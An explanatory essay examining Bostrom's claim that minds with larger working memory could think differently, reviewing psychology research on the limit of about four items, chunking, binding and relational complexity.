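# Human working-memory limits and what a mind with far more working memory could think

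## The claim that a mind with more working memory could think differently

Working memory is the information that a mind keeps available and can operate on during a task. People use it to remember the start of a long sentence until they reach the end, or to add up a restaurant bill in their heads. The psychologist Nelson Cowan, in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), put the human limit at three to five items. A machine intelligence might hold vastly more, and it might then be able to think things that people cannot. Or it might have the same thoughts as people, only faster and with fewer mistakes.

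Long-term memory is the store of what a person has learned over a lifetime, such as words, faces and the multiplication table. Its contents can last for decades without effort. The contents of working memory disappear after about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing them, according to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. In Cowan's model the two overlap, because working memory draws on the currently active part of long-term memory, with a still smaller part in the focus of attention. Psychologists also use the term "working memory" loosely, and Cowan counted three different definitions in *What are the differences between long-term, short-term, and working memory?* (2008). One definition he reports in *The many faces of working memory and short-term storage* is a small amount of information that is temporarily easier to access. The definition above adds that the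 mind can operate on the information, which matters here because a mind could have easy access to a great deal of information and still work on very little of it at a time.

Multiplying 47 by 36 mentally illustrates the limit of working memory. One way is to multiply 47 by 30, then 47 by 6, and add the results. The person has to remember the first product, 1,410, while working out 47 times 6, which takes two smaller products, 240 and 42. Just after reaching 240, the person is holding at least four items, or separate things, in working memory: 1,410, 240, and the 7 and 6 that still have to be multiplied.

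What counts as one item in working memory depends on what the person already knows. An adult can hold 47 as a single familiar number, while a child who has just learned to read digits may have to hold a 4 and a 7. The adult's 47 is a chunk, a group of elements held as one item because long-term memory already links them.

The items are no use without the links between them. The 3 in 36 means thirty only because of its place, and someone who remembers the 3 but forgets the place will multiply 47 by 3, get 141, and end up with 423 instead of 1,692. A temporary link of this sort, between an item and its place, role or property, is a binding. (Another example, from *Individual differences in working memory capacity moderate effects of post-learning activity*, is the link between a word on a list and its position on the list.)

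Multiplying 47 by 36 is easy with pencil and paper. Six times 7 is 42, so the person writes the 2 and carries the 4. Six times 4 is 24, and the carried 4 makes it 28, so the first row reads 282. The person works out the second row the same way, shifted one column to the left, and then adds the rows. The person never has to hold much more than two digits and a carry in mind, because the paper holds the partial products and the columns record the bindings between digits and place values. Paper is one kind of external memory, which is anything outside working memory that a person can write to and read back. The method is an example of working in steps, which means replacing one thought that needs many items with a series of thoughts that each need few. It gives the right answer, 1,692, without any increase in the person's working memory.

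A computer's RAM, which holds running programs and their data, is more like the paper than like working memory. RAM holds billions of values, but an ordinary processor does arithmetic on only a few at a time, after copying them into small slots called registers. Registers are a better comparison for working memory. The psychologist Jeff Rouder made that comparison in an interview with Medical Xpress (2008), saying that every object takes up one register and each person has a fixed number of them.

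Unlike a computer register, a chunk has no fixed size in bits. (A bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives, as George Miller explained in 1956.) People can repeat back far more words when the words form a meaningful sentence, which Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) take as a sign that long-term memory is helping, in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*. So four chunks can't be converted into bits and compared with sixteen gigabytes.

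### Bostrom's passage and an early doubt about it

The idea of a mind that can take in much more at once is old. John Locke imagined angels who could survey all their knowledge at once, and Stephen Wolfram has recently written about what bigger brains might think. The most relevant version here comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The third chapter of his *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones, the fourth of which is storage capacity. Bostrom writes that humans can hold no more than some four or five chunks at a time, though in a note he calls this an oversimplification, since the number depends on the information and the task. He warns against comparing that figure directly with a computer's RAM, but he thinks it clear that better hardware will make larger working memories possible. Minds with such memories, he writes, might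 "intuitively grasp complex relationships that humans can only fumblingly handle via plodding calculation".

Bostrom says it is "clear" that machines will be able to have larger working memories, but only that they "might" therefore grasp directly things that humans have to calculate. He supports the second claim with a single example, again in a note, about Boolean concepts, which are categories defined by logical rules. For instance, an experimenter might sort cards with shapes that are red or blue and round or square into two piles without giving the rule. The rule "red" has one literal, or simple condition, while "red and round, or blue and square" has four. Bostrom reports that the difficulty of learning such a category rises in proportion to the length of the shortest formula that expresses it, and that people find even formulas of three or four literals very hard to learn.

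Human learning runs into trouble strikingly soon, but this is fairly weak evidence for the claim. A person who cannot see the rule can write down candidate rules and test them one at a time, and a person who is given the rule can easily sort the cards. A mind with more working memory might simply see the pattern. That depends on whether a shortage of working memory is what makes long formulas hard to learn, which the relation between length and difficulty doesn't establish on its own.

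Sotala (2012) made a more modest claim two years before the book, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. Sotala argued that extra parallel processing power might not make a digital mind faster, because some problems can't be split into parts that run side by side. But it could provide something like a larger working memory, letting the mind follow more trains of thought at once and consider more when making a decision. Such a mind would think better than a person, but the argument doesn't imply that any single one of its thoughts would be beyond a person's reach.

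In October 2014 *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's discussion post on Bostrom's chapter, repeated the point that better memory looked feasible for machines. In the comment thread *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, one participant was not sure why the advantage in working memory was supposed to be so clear, beyond the general expectation that machines could be better at everything. If working memory is like a sheet of paper at one's side, the participant reasoned, people more or less have the advantage already, although the paper could be better integrated with the mind. If working memory instead involves actively juggling ideas in some way, there is no extra reason to expect machines to do a lot better at it, at least until somebody explains why the human capacity is so small.

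Another participant answered the first half of the dilemma by pointing out that a computer can read or overwrite the equivalent of a library within seconds, while copying out the contents of its RAM by hand would probably take longer than a human life. This is a good argument that computers have better storage than paper, but it leaves the second half of the dilemma unanswered.

### The argument in four premises

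Bostrom did not set his claim out step by step. Filled in, the argument looks like this:

1. Humans hold very few items in working memory.
2. This limit restricts what humans can think, and not only what they can store for a few seconds.
3. A machine could hold far more items, in the same sense of "hold".
4. Some thoughts need more items at once than humans can hold, and working in steps cannot replace them.

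Hardly anyone disputes the first premise as a rough statement, but it is less informative than it looks because a single chunk can contain a lot of information. A third member of the reading group suspected that each chunk brings along so many associations that even a few chunks amount to a great deal of information. If so, a person who learns better chunks can think about more without holding more items in mind.

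Cowan's *The Magical Mystery Four* supports the second premise on general grounds, arguing that people can complete cognitive tasks only if they can hold information while they process it. The experimental evidence is more mixed. Hitch and colleagues recount experiments from some fifty years ago in which they filled the short-term memory of healthy adults with irrelevant material, then had them reason, understand prose and learn lists of words. When the load took up all of short-term memory, performance on all three tasks got only moderately worse. A load well below the limit did little or no harm. One neurological patient could repeat back very little of what he heard, yet had no obvious general problem with thinking.

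Hitch and colleagues concluded that brief storage is only one part of working memory, and that another component, also limited in capacity, controls attention. Filling the store did interfere with thought, which supports a weak form of the second premise. Their conclusion also means that a machine with an enormous store and no other improvement would overcome only part of what limits people.

That bears directly on the third premise, which depends on the words "in the same sense." It is trivial to build a machine that stores more than four things, but the premise is about a machine that can relate thousands of items to one another in a single act of thought, as a person can with three or four. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), discussing Bostrom, allowed that a system might be superintelligent because it had a very large memory together with a very efficient and reliable way of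 indexing and retrieving its contents. Without something of that kind, the machine just has a bigger sheet of paper, and the participant who doubted Bostrom would be right.

The fourth premise separates new kinds of thought from faster and more reliable thought. Multiplication does not support it, because many people who can't multiply 47 by 36 in their heads can do it in small steps with a pencil. To defend the premise, one has to find thoughts that can't be broken into such steps, that would take too many steps to finish, or for which going through the steps isn't the same as having the thought.

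### Three possible conclusions

If the first three premises are true and the fourth is false, the machine's thinking differs from a person's only in degree. The machine sees at once that 47 times 36 is 1,692, while a person needs half a minute and a pencil. Over a career in engineering or mathematics, the time saved could add up to an enormous advantage, but a person could still reach every thought the machine had.

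A stronger result is a practical difference in kind, where the machine has thoughts that humans could reach in principle, but not within a lifetime or not without ruinous error. For example, multiplying two numbers of a million digits each by the school method takes about a trillion single-digit products. At one per second, without sleep, that is roughly 31,700 years of work, and a very careful person who slips once in a million products would make about a million mistakes.

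Bostrom himself takes this practical view, judging a mind by what it can achieve with finite memory and in reasonable time. He grants in a note that an average human with unlimited scrap paper and time could carry out the operations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows simple rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. By the standard account of computation, such a machine can compute anything computable, so in one formal sense the human and the superintelligence are equals. Bostrom thinks this equality is beside the point. He writes that a person with an IQ of 85 could learn to follow a Turing machine's rules but would presumably still never come up with general relativity independently.

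But a task can be impractical for reasons other than a small working memory. The person with the million-digit numbers is slow. If that person worked a billion times faster, still with a working memory of four items, the trillion products would take about 17 minutes. The person would still make mistakes but could check the work quickly. An example of a practical gap therefore supports the claim about working memory only if it shows that holding more items would itself save steps or prevent errors.

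The strongest conclusion is that a mind with more working memory could differ from ours in kind, having thoughts that humans could not have even with unlimited time, paper and care. Bostrom's note about the Turing machine nearly rules this out where only the answer matters, since a patient enough human could compute the answer too. But having a thought may involve more than arriving at its result. Someone who follows the rules for ten thousand years and writes down the last line of a proof may have no idea why the theorem is true. The conclusion is still open if understanding requires holding all the parts in mind at once, because no amount of paper would make that possible, but it probably fails if understanding can be built up in small steps.

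Examples would help decide the matter, but they are hard to find. Bostrom gives two possible reasons why nobody can list all the intellectual tasks that only a superintelligence could perform. People may not have tried very hard, since there is little point in describing jobs that no one can do, or humans may lack the brains to conceive of some of those tasks. The second reason may well be correct, but examples would be just as scarce if there were no thoughts beyond human reach, so their scarcity is weak evidence for either side.

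## How many things people can hold in mind

The first premise of the argument is that humans hold very few items in working memory. The best-known estimate is seven, but psychologists now more often say four, and some doubt that a count of items is the right measure at all. What a machine would gain by holding more depends partly on which view is right.

### Where seven comes from

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) compared two kinds of experiment that seemed to show the same limit. One kind tested how many levels of a simple quality people can tell apart. For example, listeners heard a tone, gave it a number, and then learned the correct number. They never confused the tones when there were two or three, rarely when there were four, and often when there were five or more. However many tones the experimenter used, a listener could sort them into only about six classes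 without error. People could tell apart about five loudnesses, four strengths of salt water, and 10 to 15 positions along a line. The average across all the qualities Miller looked at was about 6.5 categories.

The other kind of experiment measured memory span, the longest list that a person can repeat right after hearing it. The span is about seven items for many kinds of material. Miller at first suspected that the limit of about seven had the same cause in both kinds of experiment, but then decided that this was "a fundamental mistake".

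Miller used bits of information to compare the limit on judging single tones with the limit on immediate memory. Picking out one tone from six takes about 2.5 bits. If bits also limited memory span, people could hold the same number of bits in any form. Seven decimal digits, at 3.3 bits each, come to about 23 bits, so people should also be able to recall 23 binary digits, at one bit each, but only two or three random words from a list of a thousand, at about ten bits each. When J. R. M. Hayes ran the test, people recalled about nine binary digits (9 bits) and about five words (some 50 bits). Miller concluded that the number of bits limits people's judgments of single tones, while the number of chunks, such as digits or words, limits their immediate memory.

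People can hold more information by packing more into each chunk. Miller called this recoding, and his best example is an experiment by Sidney Smith. The string 101000100111001110 has 18 binary digits, twice what most people can repeat. Split into threes it becomes 101, 000, 100, 111, 001, 110, and someone who knows that these groups stand for 5, 0, 4, 7, 1 and 6 has only six digits to remember. Smith taught schemes like this to 20 people for five or ten minutes. They all improved, but less than he expected, apparently because they lost part of the next group while still translating the last one. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic. He could already remember 12 of the translated digits, an unusually good span, so with groups of three he could remember 36 binary digits. With larger groups he reached about 40.

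Miller never claimed that seven was a constant of the human mind. He listed the seven seas, the seven deadly sins and several more sevens, then wrote that he suspected "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence", but his readers remembered the number better than his doubt. In *George Miller’s Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, Cowan (2015) found it odd that so little research on the size of the limit was done in the roughly 40 years after Miller's article.

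### Why the figure fell to four

A person who repeats back seven or eight digits is probably using tricks. One is rehearsal, such as muttering five of the digits under their breath while keeping the other three in mind. Another is grouping. The string fbicbsibmirs has twelve letters, but an American who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four things to remember. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan argued that the underlying capacity shows up only when experimenters prevent both rehearsal and grouping.

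To prevent rehearsal, experimenters can have people say "the, the, the" over and over while they listen to a list. To discourage grouping, they can make every list from the same few words, so that long-term memory offers little help with the order of any particular list. Cowan found nine studies that did roughly this, and worked out 17 estimates of capacity from them. All but one came to between three and five items. (The exception was 2.4, and he could not explain it.)

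In a 1999 experiment, Cowan and colleagues also had people play a rhyming game on a computer while ignoring digits read out over headphones. Now and then the game vanished and they had to type in the digits they had just heard. Adults got about 3.5 digits in the right positions, whether the list was short or long. When they paid attention to the lists, they got about 5.4 and did better on longer lists. The constant 3.5 is more telling, since one would expect it from a store that fills up. But people did much better when digits counted in any position, so the limit may be on the links between digits and their positions rather than on the digits themselves.

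Four is only an average. In the same experiment some adults managed about two digits and one managed almost six.

Herbert Simon tested his own memory informally and found that he could recall seven short words in a row. With whole phrases, such as "four score and seven years ago" and "All's fair in love and war", he could reliably recall only three and sometimes four, probably because phrases are too long to rehearse.

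Seven and four can therefore both be right, as measurements of different things. Kazerounian and Grossberg (2014), in *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, point out that Grossberg's theory of working memory predicted this before Cowan's review. According to the theory, people can keep about seven items in order when learned patterns in long-term memory support the list, and about four without that support.

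### Counting items with coloured squares

Much of the evidence for a limit of four items comes from pictures. In the best-known experiment, a change-detection task by Steven Luck and Edward Vogel (1997), people saw one to 12 small coloured squares for a tenth of a second. After a blank of nine-tenths of a second, the squares came back, sometimes with one in a new colour, and people had to say whether anything had changed. They were almost perfect with up to three squares, slightly worse with four, and much worse with more.

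Luck and Vogel also used bars that could differ in size, orientation, colour and whether they had a gap in the middle. Cowan reports in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* that people could watch all four features for a change as easily as one. Someone who remembers four bars this way has 16 features in mind. So an item, at least in this task, seems to be a whole object.

Cowan worked out a way to turn people's answers into a number of items. It applies to a version of the task in which the experimenter points to one square in the second display and asks whether that square has changed. Suppose there are N squares and the person remembers K of them. The chance that the experimenter points to one of the remembered squares is K/N, and in that case the person answers correctly. Otherwise the person has to guess, and says "changed" with some probability g. If H is the proportion of real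 changes that the person reports (hits), and F is the proportion of unchanged squares that the person wrongly calls changed (false alarms), then:

H = K/N + (1 − K/N) × g

F = (1 − K/N) × g

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the guessing and leaves H − F = K/N, so

K = N(H − F)

With eight squares, 70% hits and 20% false alarms, K is 8 × (0.7 − 0.2), or 4. The person remembers four of the squares. When tested on one of the other four, the person guesses "changed" 40% of the time, which produces all of the false alarms and the remaining hits.

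The subtraction matters because a person can get a high hit rate without remembering the squares. Someone who says every square changed will get 100% hits and 100% false alarms, and the formula correctly gives that person a K of zero.

*Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) lists several weaknesses of the formula. It assumes that people pay full attention on every trial. It can give a negative capacity if someone has more false alarms than hits. It also can't give a K above N, the number of items shown, so an experimenter who shows only four squares can't detect that someone could have remembered six. Studies of young adults often find an average K between three and four, but several have found averages near five, and one group reported 5.67 and 5.77.

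Psychologists still dispute whether the limit is four or seven, partly because they disagree about what to count. Juan Pascual-Leone argued that Cowan had counted the things people remember but not the procedures they are carrying out, which also take attention. Counting both might have brought Cowan's estimate closer to seven. Cowan replied that Pascual-Leone's tasks gave people enough time to rehearse and group items.

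Morra and colleagues tested both explanations. People who saw the squares for five seconds instead of about a tenth of a second had a higher K, which supports Cowan's point about time. They then compared the brief squares with one of Pascual-Leone's tasks, in which people learn to press a different key for each of nine features, such as "red" or "square", and then respond to figures that combine several of them. Average capacity was one unit higher on this task than with the squares. They interpret this to mean that both tasks draw on the same capacity, and that people looking at the squares use one unit of it for the procedure. This is plausible, though a difference of one unit could have other causes. If it is right, a person comparing three things is using four units, and a mind with more capacity could use some of the extra room for more complicated procedures.

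### Slots or a shared resource

Cowan's formula assumes that a person either remembers a square or does not. This is the slots view, in which working memory has a fixed number of places, each place holds one item accurately, and any item without a place is lost. Wei Ji Ma, Masud Husain and Paul Bays argued instead for the resource view in *Changing Concepts of Working Memory* (2014). On this view, there is no maximum number of items. All the items share a limited resource, so each new one makes the memory of the others less precise.

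To separate the two views, experimenters need a task in which answers can be slightly wrong. Soni and Frank (2024) describe a common method in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*. People see several coloured bars at different angles. After a delay, they see one of the angles again in grey and pick the colour of that bar from a continuous colour wheel. If memory has slots, people should be close to the right colour for some bars and guess blindly for the rest. If memory is a shared resource, their answers should get steadily less accurate as the number of bars goes up. But a very imprecise memory can look just like a guess, which is one reason the argument has lasted two decades.

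The two views have different implications for a mind with more working memory. On the slots view, a mind with 400 slots would remember 400 colours about as well as a person remembers four, but it would remember four colours no better than the person does.

On the resource view, a mind with more working memory could use the extra resource to remember more items or to remember the same number more precisely. In a simple version, all items get equal shares, and the variance of the errors is inversely proportional to the share, so the typical error grows with the square root of the number of items. Someone who is typically off by 5 degrees on the colour wheel when remembering one colour would be off by about 14 degrees when remembering eight. A mind with a hundred times as much of the resource could remember 800 colours with the same error of 14 degrees, or the original eight with an error of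 1.4 degrees.

If the resource view is correct, people can hold eight or ten things at once, though imprecisely, and the first premise needs rewording. Their thought about eight things would be a blurred version of the machine's, so the gap looks more like a difference of degree than it does on the slots view. But much of the evidence comes from colours and angles, which people can remember approximately. It is less clear what an approximate memory of a digit or a step in a proof would be. Someone who half-remembers a 7 may report a 1, which is as bad in a calculation as forgetting the digit.

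Some researchers take mixed positions. Ronald van den Berg, Edward Awh and Ma compared several mathematical models of such data, and Morra and colleagues note that the best of them put capacity at 6.4 items. Soni and Frank built a neural network, loosely based on two parts of the brain, that has separate stores but can learn to put several similar items into one of them. They compare this to remembering "dairy, bread and fruit" instead of milk, cheese, bread, oranges and bananas, which takes three places instead of five but loses detail, such as which fruit to buy. In their simulations, the ability to merge items was more useful than extra storage. Networks that could merge items did better than networks that couldn't, even when the latter had more stores than there were items to remember.

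### Whether expertise removes the limit

Practice can help people remember more by building larger chunks, but the benefit may be limited to the kind of material they practise. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, describes a student known as S.F. who began with an ordinary span of seven digits. After more than 200 hours of practice over about a year and a half, he could repeat back about 80. S.F. was a keen runner, and he remembered many groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became a mile in 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. But when the experimenters gave him letters, he could remember only about six.

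The letters suggest that S.F. had learned a method for digits and had not enlarged his working memory, and so does the way he organised the digits. Ericsson and colleagues, whom Cowan quotes in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, found that S.F. nearly always used groups of three or four digits. He then combined these into larger groups, usually three at a time. He had trouble when he tried five, and afterwards never went above four. A hierarchy like this can cover many digits without the person keeping more than four things together at any level. Four digits in each group, four groups in each larger group and four larger groups make 64 digits, and one more level would make 256.

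Chess players seem to do something similar. According to Fernand Gobet and Simon, whom Cowan also cites, experts hold the same number of chunks as weaker players, but their chunks are larger.

Ericsson and Walter Kintsch (1995) developed this into a theory of long-term working memory. They argued that skilled people can store new information in long-term memory while still working on a task, and keep in mind only a few cues for retrieving it. Cowan gives an everyday example of the same idea. A shopper who has forgotten part of a list remembers that it had three fruits and that apples and bananas are already in the basket, and works out the third from that. The missing fruit was never in working memory during the search, yet it was easier to find than a fruit that had not been on the list.

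This seriously challenges the first premise, because an expert can quickly retrieve thousands of facts. Cowan himself accepts that a chunk made from things already in long-term memory has no maximum size, and that people should be able to keep gradually enlarging their chunks indefinitely.

Still, there are reasons to think expertise works around the limit without removing it. Most obviously, it doesn't transfer, as the letters showed. It is also slow to acquire. And on Cowan's account, people can combine things into a new chunk only while holding them all in the focus of attention. They can therefore join only about four at a time, so experts must build large chunks in many small steps.

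Being able to recall information also differs from having it all in mind at once. S.F. could recite 80 digits, but he recalled them group by group. To check whether the 5th digit matched the 62nd, he would presumably have had to recall one group, pick out the digit, and remember it while he looked for the other. A mind that held 80 separate digits at once could compare any two directly. It might also notice a pattern across the whole list that S.F.'s grouping had split up.

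The first premise is best supported for unfamiliar material. People can keep only about four things in mind at once when they have not already learned to connect them. Someone who has studied a field for decades still holds only a few items at once, but that number is a much worse guide to what they can think about in that field. A machine with a larger working memory would have its clearest advantage on material that nobody has yet had the chance to organize into good chunks.

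### Seeing more than one can hold

All these experiments measure what people can report or use, but people may be conscious of much more. The classic evidence is an experiment by George Sperling (1960), which Cowan describes in detail in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*. Sperling showed people a grid of letters, for example three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. When he asked for all of the letters, people could name about four, but they often insisted that they had seen more than they could remember.

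To check, Sperling played a tone just after the letters disappeared to tell people which row to report. They could name most or all of the four letters in that row. They hadn't known in advance which row he would ask for, so information about most of the twelve letters must still have been available when the tone sounded. This information faded very quickly. If the tone came a second late, people could name only about 1.3 letters from the row, which over three rows comes to about four again. A version with spoken letters and numbers gave a similar result, except that the extra information lasted about four seconds.

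In *Consciousness, Accessibility, and the Mesh between Psychology and Neuroscience* (2007), the philosopher Ned Block accepted people's reports that they saw all of the letters. The experiment shows that they had detailed information about nearly all of them. Block argued that the simplest explanation is that people consciously experienced nearly all of the letters but could move only about four into working memory before the rest faded. If so, conscious experience has a larger capacity than working memory, and the limit of four applies to what people can do with their experience.

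Sid Kouider and colleagues gave a different explanation in *How Rich Is Consciousness?* (2010). People might be conscious of parts of every letter, such as a curve or a slanted line, but conscious of whole letters only where they attend. Because they expect letters, they have the impression that they saw a full grid of them. In an earlier experiment, Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Kouider put rotated and mirror-image letters in parts of the display that people were not asked to report, and people often believed they had seen ordinary letters there. The tone could then draw attention to a row while the information about it still lasted, making its whole letters conscious for the first time. Cowan's theory fits this explanation, since he assumes people are aware only of what is in the focus of attention.

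The false letters show that people can be wrong about what they saw outside the focus of attention, which weakens Block's appeal to their reports. They don't show that people saw only fragments, because someone can have a detailed experience and misremember or misjudge it a moment later. Any test has to rely on people's reports, so an experiment of this kind seems unlikely to settle the matter.

If Block is right, people already experience the whole grid, and a mind that could hold all twelve letters in working memory would gain the ability to name and compare them all. If Kouider and colleagues are right, such a mind might also see more than people do, because it could be conscious of twelve whole letters, while a person is conscious of four and some scattered lines.

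## Holding items and holding the relations between them

The second premise is that the limit on working memory restricts thought as well as storage. Some psychologists think the limit applies mainly to bindings, the links between items and their places or roles. Writing things down helps less with bindings than with items, because a person has to put the links together mentally to understand anything new.

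### Remembering the words but not their places

In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (2019), Klaus Oberauer tested this idea with lists of words. Twenty students in Zurich saw lists of two, four, six or eight nouns. The nouns appeared one per second, each in its own frame in a row across the screen. A second after the last word, a question mark appeared in one of the frames, and the students had to pick the word that had been there from a set of options that included other words from the list and new words.

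Suppose the list has eight words, and the options are those eight and four new ones. A student who remembers the words but has forgotten which one was in the frame with the question mark will guess among the eight and never pick a new word. A student who has forgotten the words as well will guess among all twelve and pick a new word a third of the time. So researchers can use the wrong answers to tell whether students have forgotten the words or only which frame each word was in.

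Students made more mistakes with longer lists. Nearly all of the extra mistakes were other words from the same list, and students hardly ever chose a new word. Adding more new words to the options made little difference to their accuracy, but adding more words from the list made the task much harder. Oberauer fitted two mathematical models to the answers, one in which people either remember something or don't, and one in which memories vary in strength. In both models, memory for the words' places clearly got worse as the lists grew. Memory for the words themselves changed little, rising slightly in one model and falling slightly in the other.

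The words in that experiment came from a pool of 1,198, so a student seldom saw the same word twice. In a second experiment, Oberauer reused the same 16 words, and students had to tell the words on the current list from words they had seen a minute earlier. Cowan (2022) reanalysed the results in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*. When the options were all the words on the list and four new ones, students chose correctly 96% of the time with four-word lists and 62% of the time with eight-word lists. With the longer lists, 29% of their answers were other words from the list and 9% were new words. Most mistakes were still about places, but the students had also forgotten some of the words.

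Cowan accepts that there is a limit on remembering places, but argues that there is also one on remembering words. His simplest evidence comes from trials where students chose between the right word and one that wasn't on the list, so they didn't need to remember any places. With eight-word lists, their accuracy implied that they remembered about 6.4 of the words. Cowan describes this as a second kind of binding, between a word and the list it was on. If he is right, both limits are on remembering links, since the students knew all 16 words and forgot only which ones had just appeared and where.

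### Why losing the links matters

Someone who hears that John loves Mary and Tom loves Wendy has four names and two roles to remember. If they remember the names and roles but forget the pairings, they know that John and Tom are in love and that Mary and Wendy are loved, but they can't work out who will be upset if Mary moves away. (The names come from Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*.) An old friend of both couples would know, because the pairings are already in the friend's long-term memory. Temporary bindings in working memory matter when the arrangement is new, and most reasoning is about new arrangements of familiar things.

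Oberauer thinks this is why people who do well on tests of working memory also tend to reason well. In *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?* (2013), Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer gave people several kinds of working-memory test, along with tests of how well they form and update arbitrary links. After correcting for measurement error, they found that the ability common to the working-memory tests correlated perfectly with the ability to form links. A twin study, *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, also supports this. It reports a correlation of 0.52 between reasoning and working memory. Genes accounted for most of the overlap, and largely the same genetic influences affected how well people handled complex relations.

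Correlations like these fit the second premise but can't establish it, because people who concentrate well might do better on all of these tests, whatever the size of their working memory. *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands cannot be used to test* describes the mechanism behind the correlation as still elusive. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* lists at least seven rival accounts of what limits working memory, only one of which is the number of relations. A better test would keep all the information in view, so that people had nothing to memorise, and make only the relations harder.

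### Relational complexity

Halford, Wilson and Phillips proposed measuring the difficulty of a thought by the number of variables a person has to relate in a single step. They call this number relational complexity. "A whale is bigger than a dolphin" has a complexity of two, since it relates a larger thing to a smaller one. The idea of speed has a complexity of three, because it relates speed, distance and time. Someone who understands it can see that covering the same distance in half the time doubles the speed, without knowing any of the numbers. A proportion, such as 2/3 = 8/12, has a complexity of four, because it relates four numbers, and a person can work out any one of them from the other three.

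The measure depends on the hardest step of a task, not on the number of steps. Counting a box of peas takes hundreds of steps, but each is easy. People can approach the same task in different ways, so Halford and colleagues rate a task by the least demanding method available to humans.

Their example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" shows what too much complexity feels like. The words are simple and the grammar is correct, but the reader has to work out who saw, who was seen, who met, who was met, and who slept, and can't settle any of these without the others. (The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept.) The sentence stays on the page, so a shortage of storage can't be the whole problem.

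Relating four variables at once is also much harder than relating two and then another two. If each variable has ten possible values, two separate relations between two variables allow 100 combinations each, or 200 in total. One relation between four variables allows 10,000. It also links six pairs of variables, while the two smaller relations link only two pairs. (The cost of binding in neural networks climbs in a similar way, as Halford and colleagues point out.)

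Halford and colleagues concluded that adults can relate about four variables in one step, although they describe this as a soft limit. The figure matches Cowan's four chunks partly because they argued that a variable is much the same thing as a chunk, and took the figure largely from experiments on chunks. They also cited a survey of 30 academics and graduate students with experience of statistics, who named the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way. But people may be poor judges of their own ability, so the claim needed a test of performance.

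### Cakes, icing and a five-way interaction

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose shoppers rate chocolate cake 10 points above carrot cake when both are plain, and 30 points above it when both have icing. Icing widens the gap by 20 points, so the preference for chocolate depends on icing, which is a two-way interaction. Now suppose those figures are for fresh cakes, and icing widens the gap by only 5 points for frozen ones. The effect of icing on the gap depends on whether the cakes are frozen, so the interaction is three-way. If that difference between fresh and frozen cakes also depends on whether the cakes are fat-free, the interaction is four-way, and most readers will have lost track of how the factors are related.

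In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker, McCredden and Bain asked people to interpret interactions like these. Thirty academics saw bar graphs and incomplete verbal descriptions of them, and had to complete the descriptions correctly (University of Queensland, *How much information is too much information?*, 2005). The graphs were about everyday things such as cakes, cars and clothes, according to *Juggling Info* (2005), a blog post that reproduces a magazine report on the study. Halford said people could not group the information into chunks in this format.

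People were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and with five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Their confidence fell too, and some people described losing track of the four-way problems partway through. A typical comment was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." Halford and colleagues concluded that people can relate about four variables at once.

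The exact limit depends on what counts as a variable. In their 1998 paper, Halford and colleagues counted the quantity on the graph as well as the factors that affect it, so a three-way interaction relates four variables. By that method, the people who managed the four-way problems were relating five. The 2005 paper puts the limit at four variables after finding that four-way problems were hard and five-way problems impossible, which seems to leave out the graphed quantity. The limit is therefore around four or five, which is too imprecise for its match with other limits of four to mean much.

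This is better evidence for the second premise than the word lists are. Academics who interpret data for a living could not describe a five-way interaction, even with the graphs in plain view. So the limit restricts what people can think in one step.

People can still find a five-way interaction by subtraction, using pencil and paper. If each factor has two values, the graph has 32 bars. Sixteen subtractions give the gap between chocolate and carrot cake in each condition, eight more give the effect of icing on those gaps, and another four, two and one account for the other three factors. None of these 31 subtractions involves more than three numbers. A person who did them would know the right answer, but it is harder to say whether they would understand it in the way they understand that icing makes chocolate cake more popular.

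### Two ways round the ceiling

People do think about things with more than four variables. Halford and colleagues describe two ways to do this: combining several variables into one and splitting the task into steps.

People can chunk a relation between several variables into a single variable. Speed relates distance and time, but a driver who reads 60 km/h on the dial can use it as one variable in a larger thought. Acceleration relates two speeds and a time, and an engineer can treat it as one variable too, multiplying it by mass to get force. Anyone who learns physics this way can reach quite advanced ideas without ever relating more than four variables at once.

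However, a chunk hides the relations inside it. Someone who knows only that one car averaged 60 km/h and another 30 km/h can't tell whether they travelled the same distance or for the same time. To find out, the person has to unpack both speeds again, which leaves more variables to relate. Halford and colleagues say the hidden relations are only temporarily inaccessible, which is true as long as the person thinks to look for them, but a person may have no reason to look. Suppose an expert has organised 50 facts into ten chunks of five. Only 100 of the 1,225 possible pairs of facts lie inside a single chunk. The chunks could hide an important connection between facts in different chunks, just as the student S.F.'s groups could hide a pattern in his digits. A mind that held all 50 facts separately would still have to notice which of the 1,225 pairs was interesting.

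Because chunks take practice to build, a person facing a new kind of problem usually has to work in steps, as with the 31 subtractions. The difficulty is finding the steps. Halford and colleagues discuss a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The puzzle is easy once someone lays out the steps. The day before yesterday was two days ago, so five days after it is three days from now. If that day is Friday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. To find these steps, a person has to grasp at least roughly how the parts are related before dealing with any of them separately.

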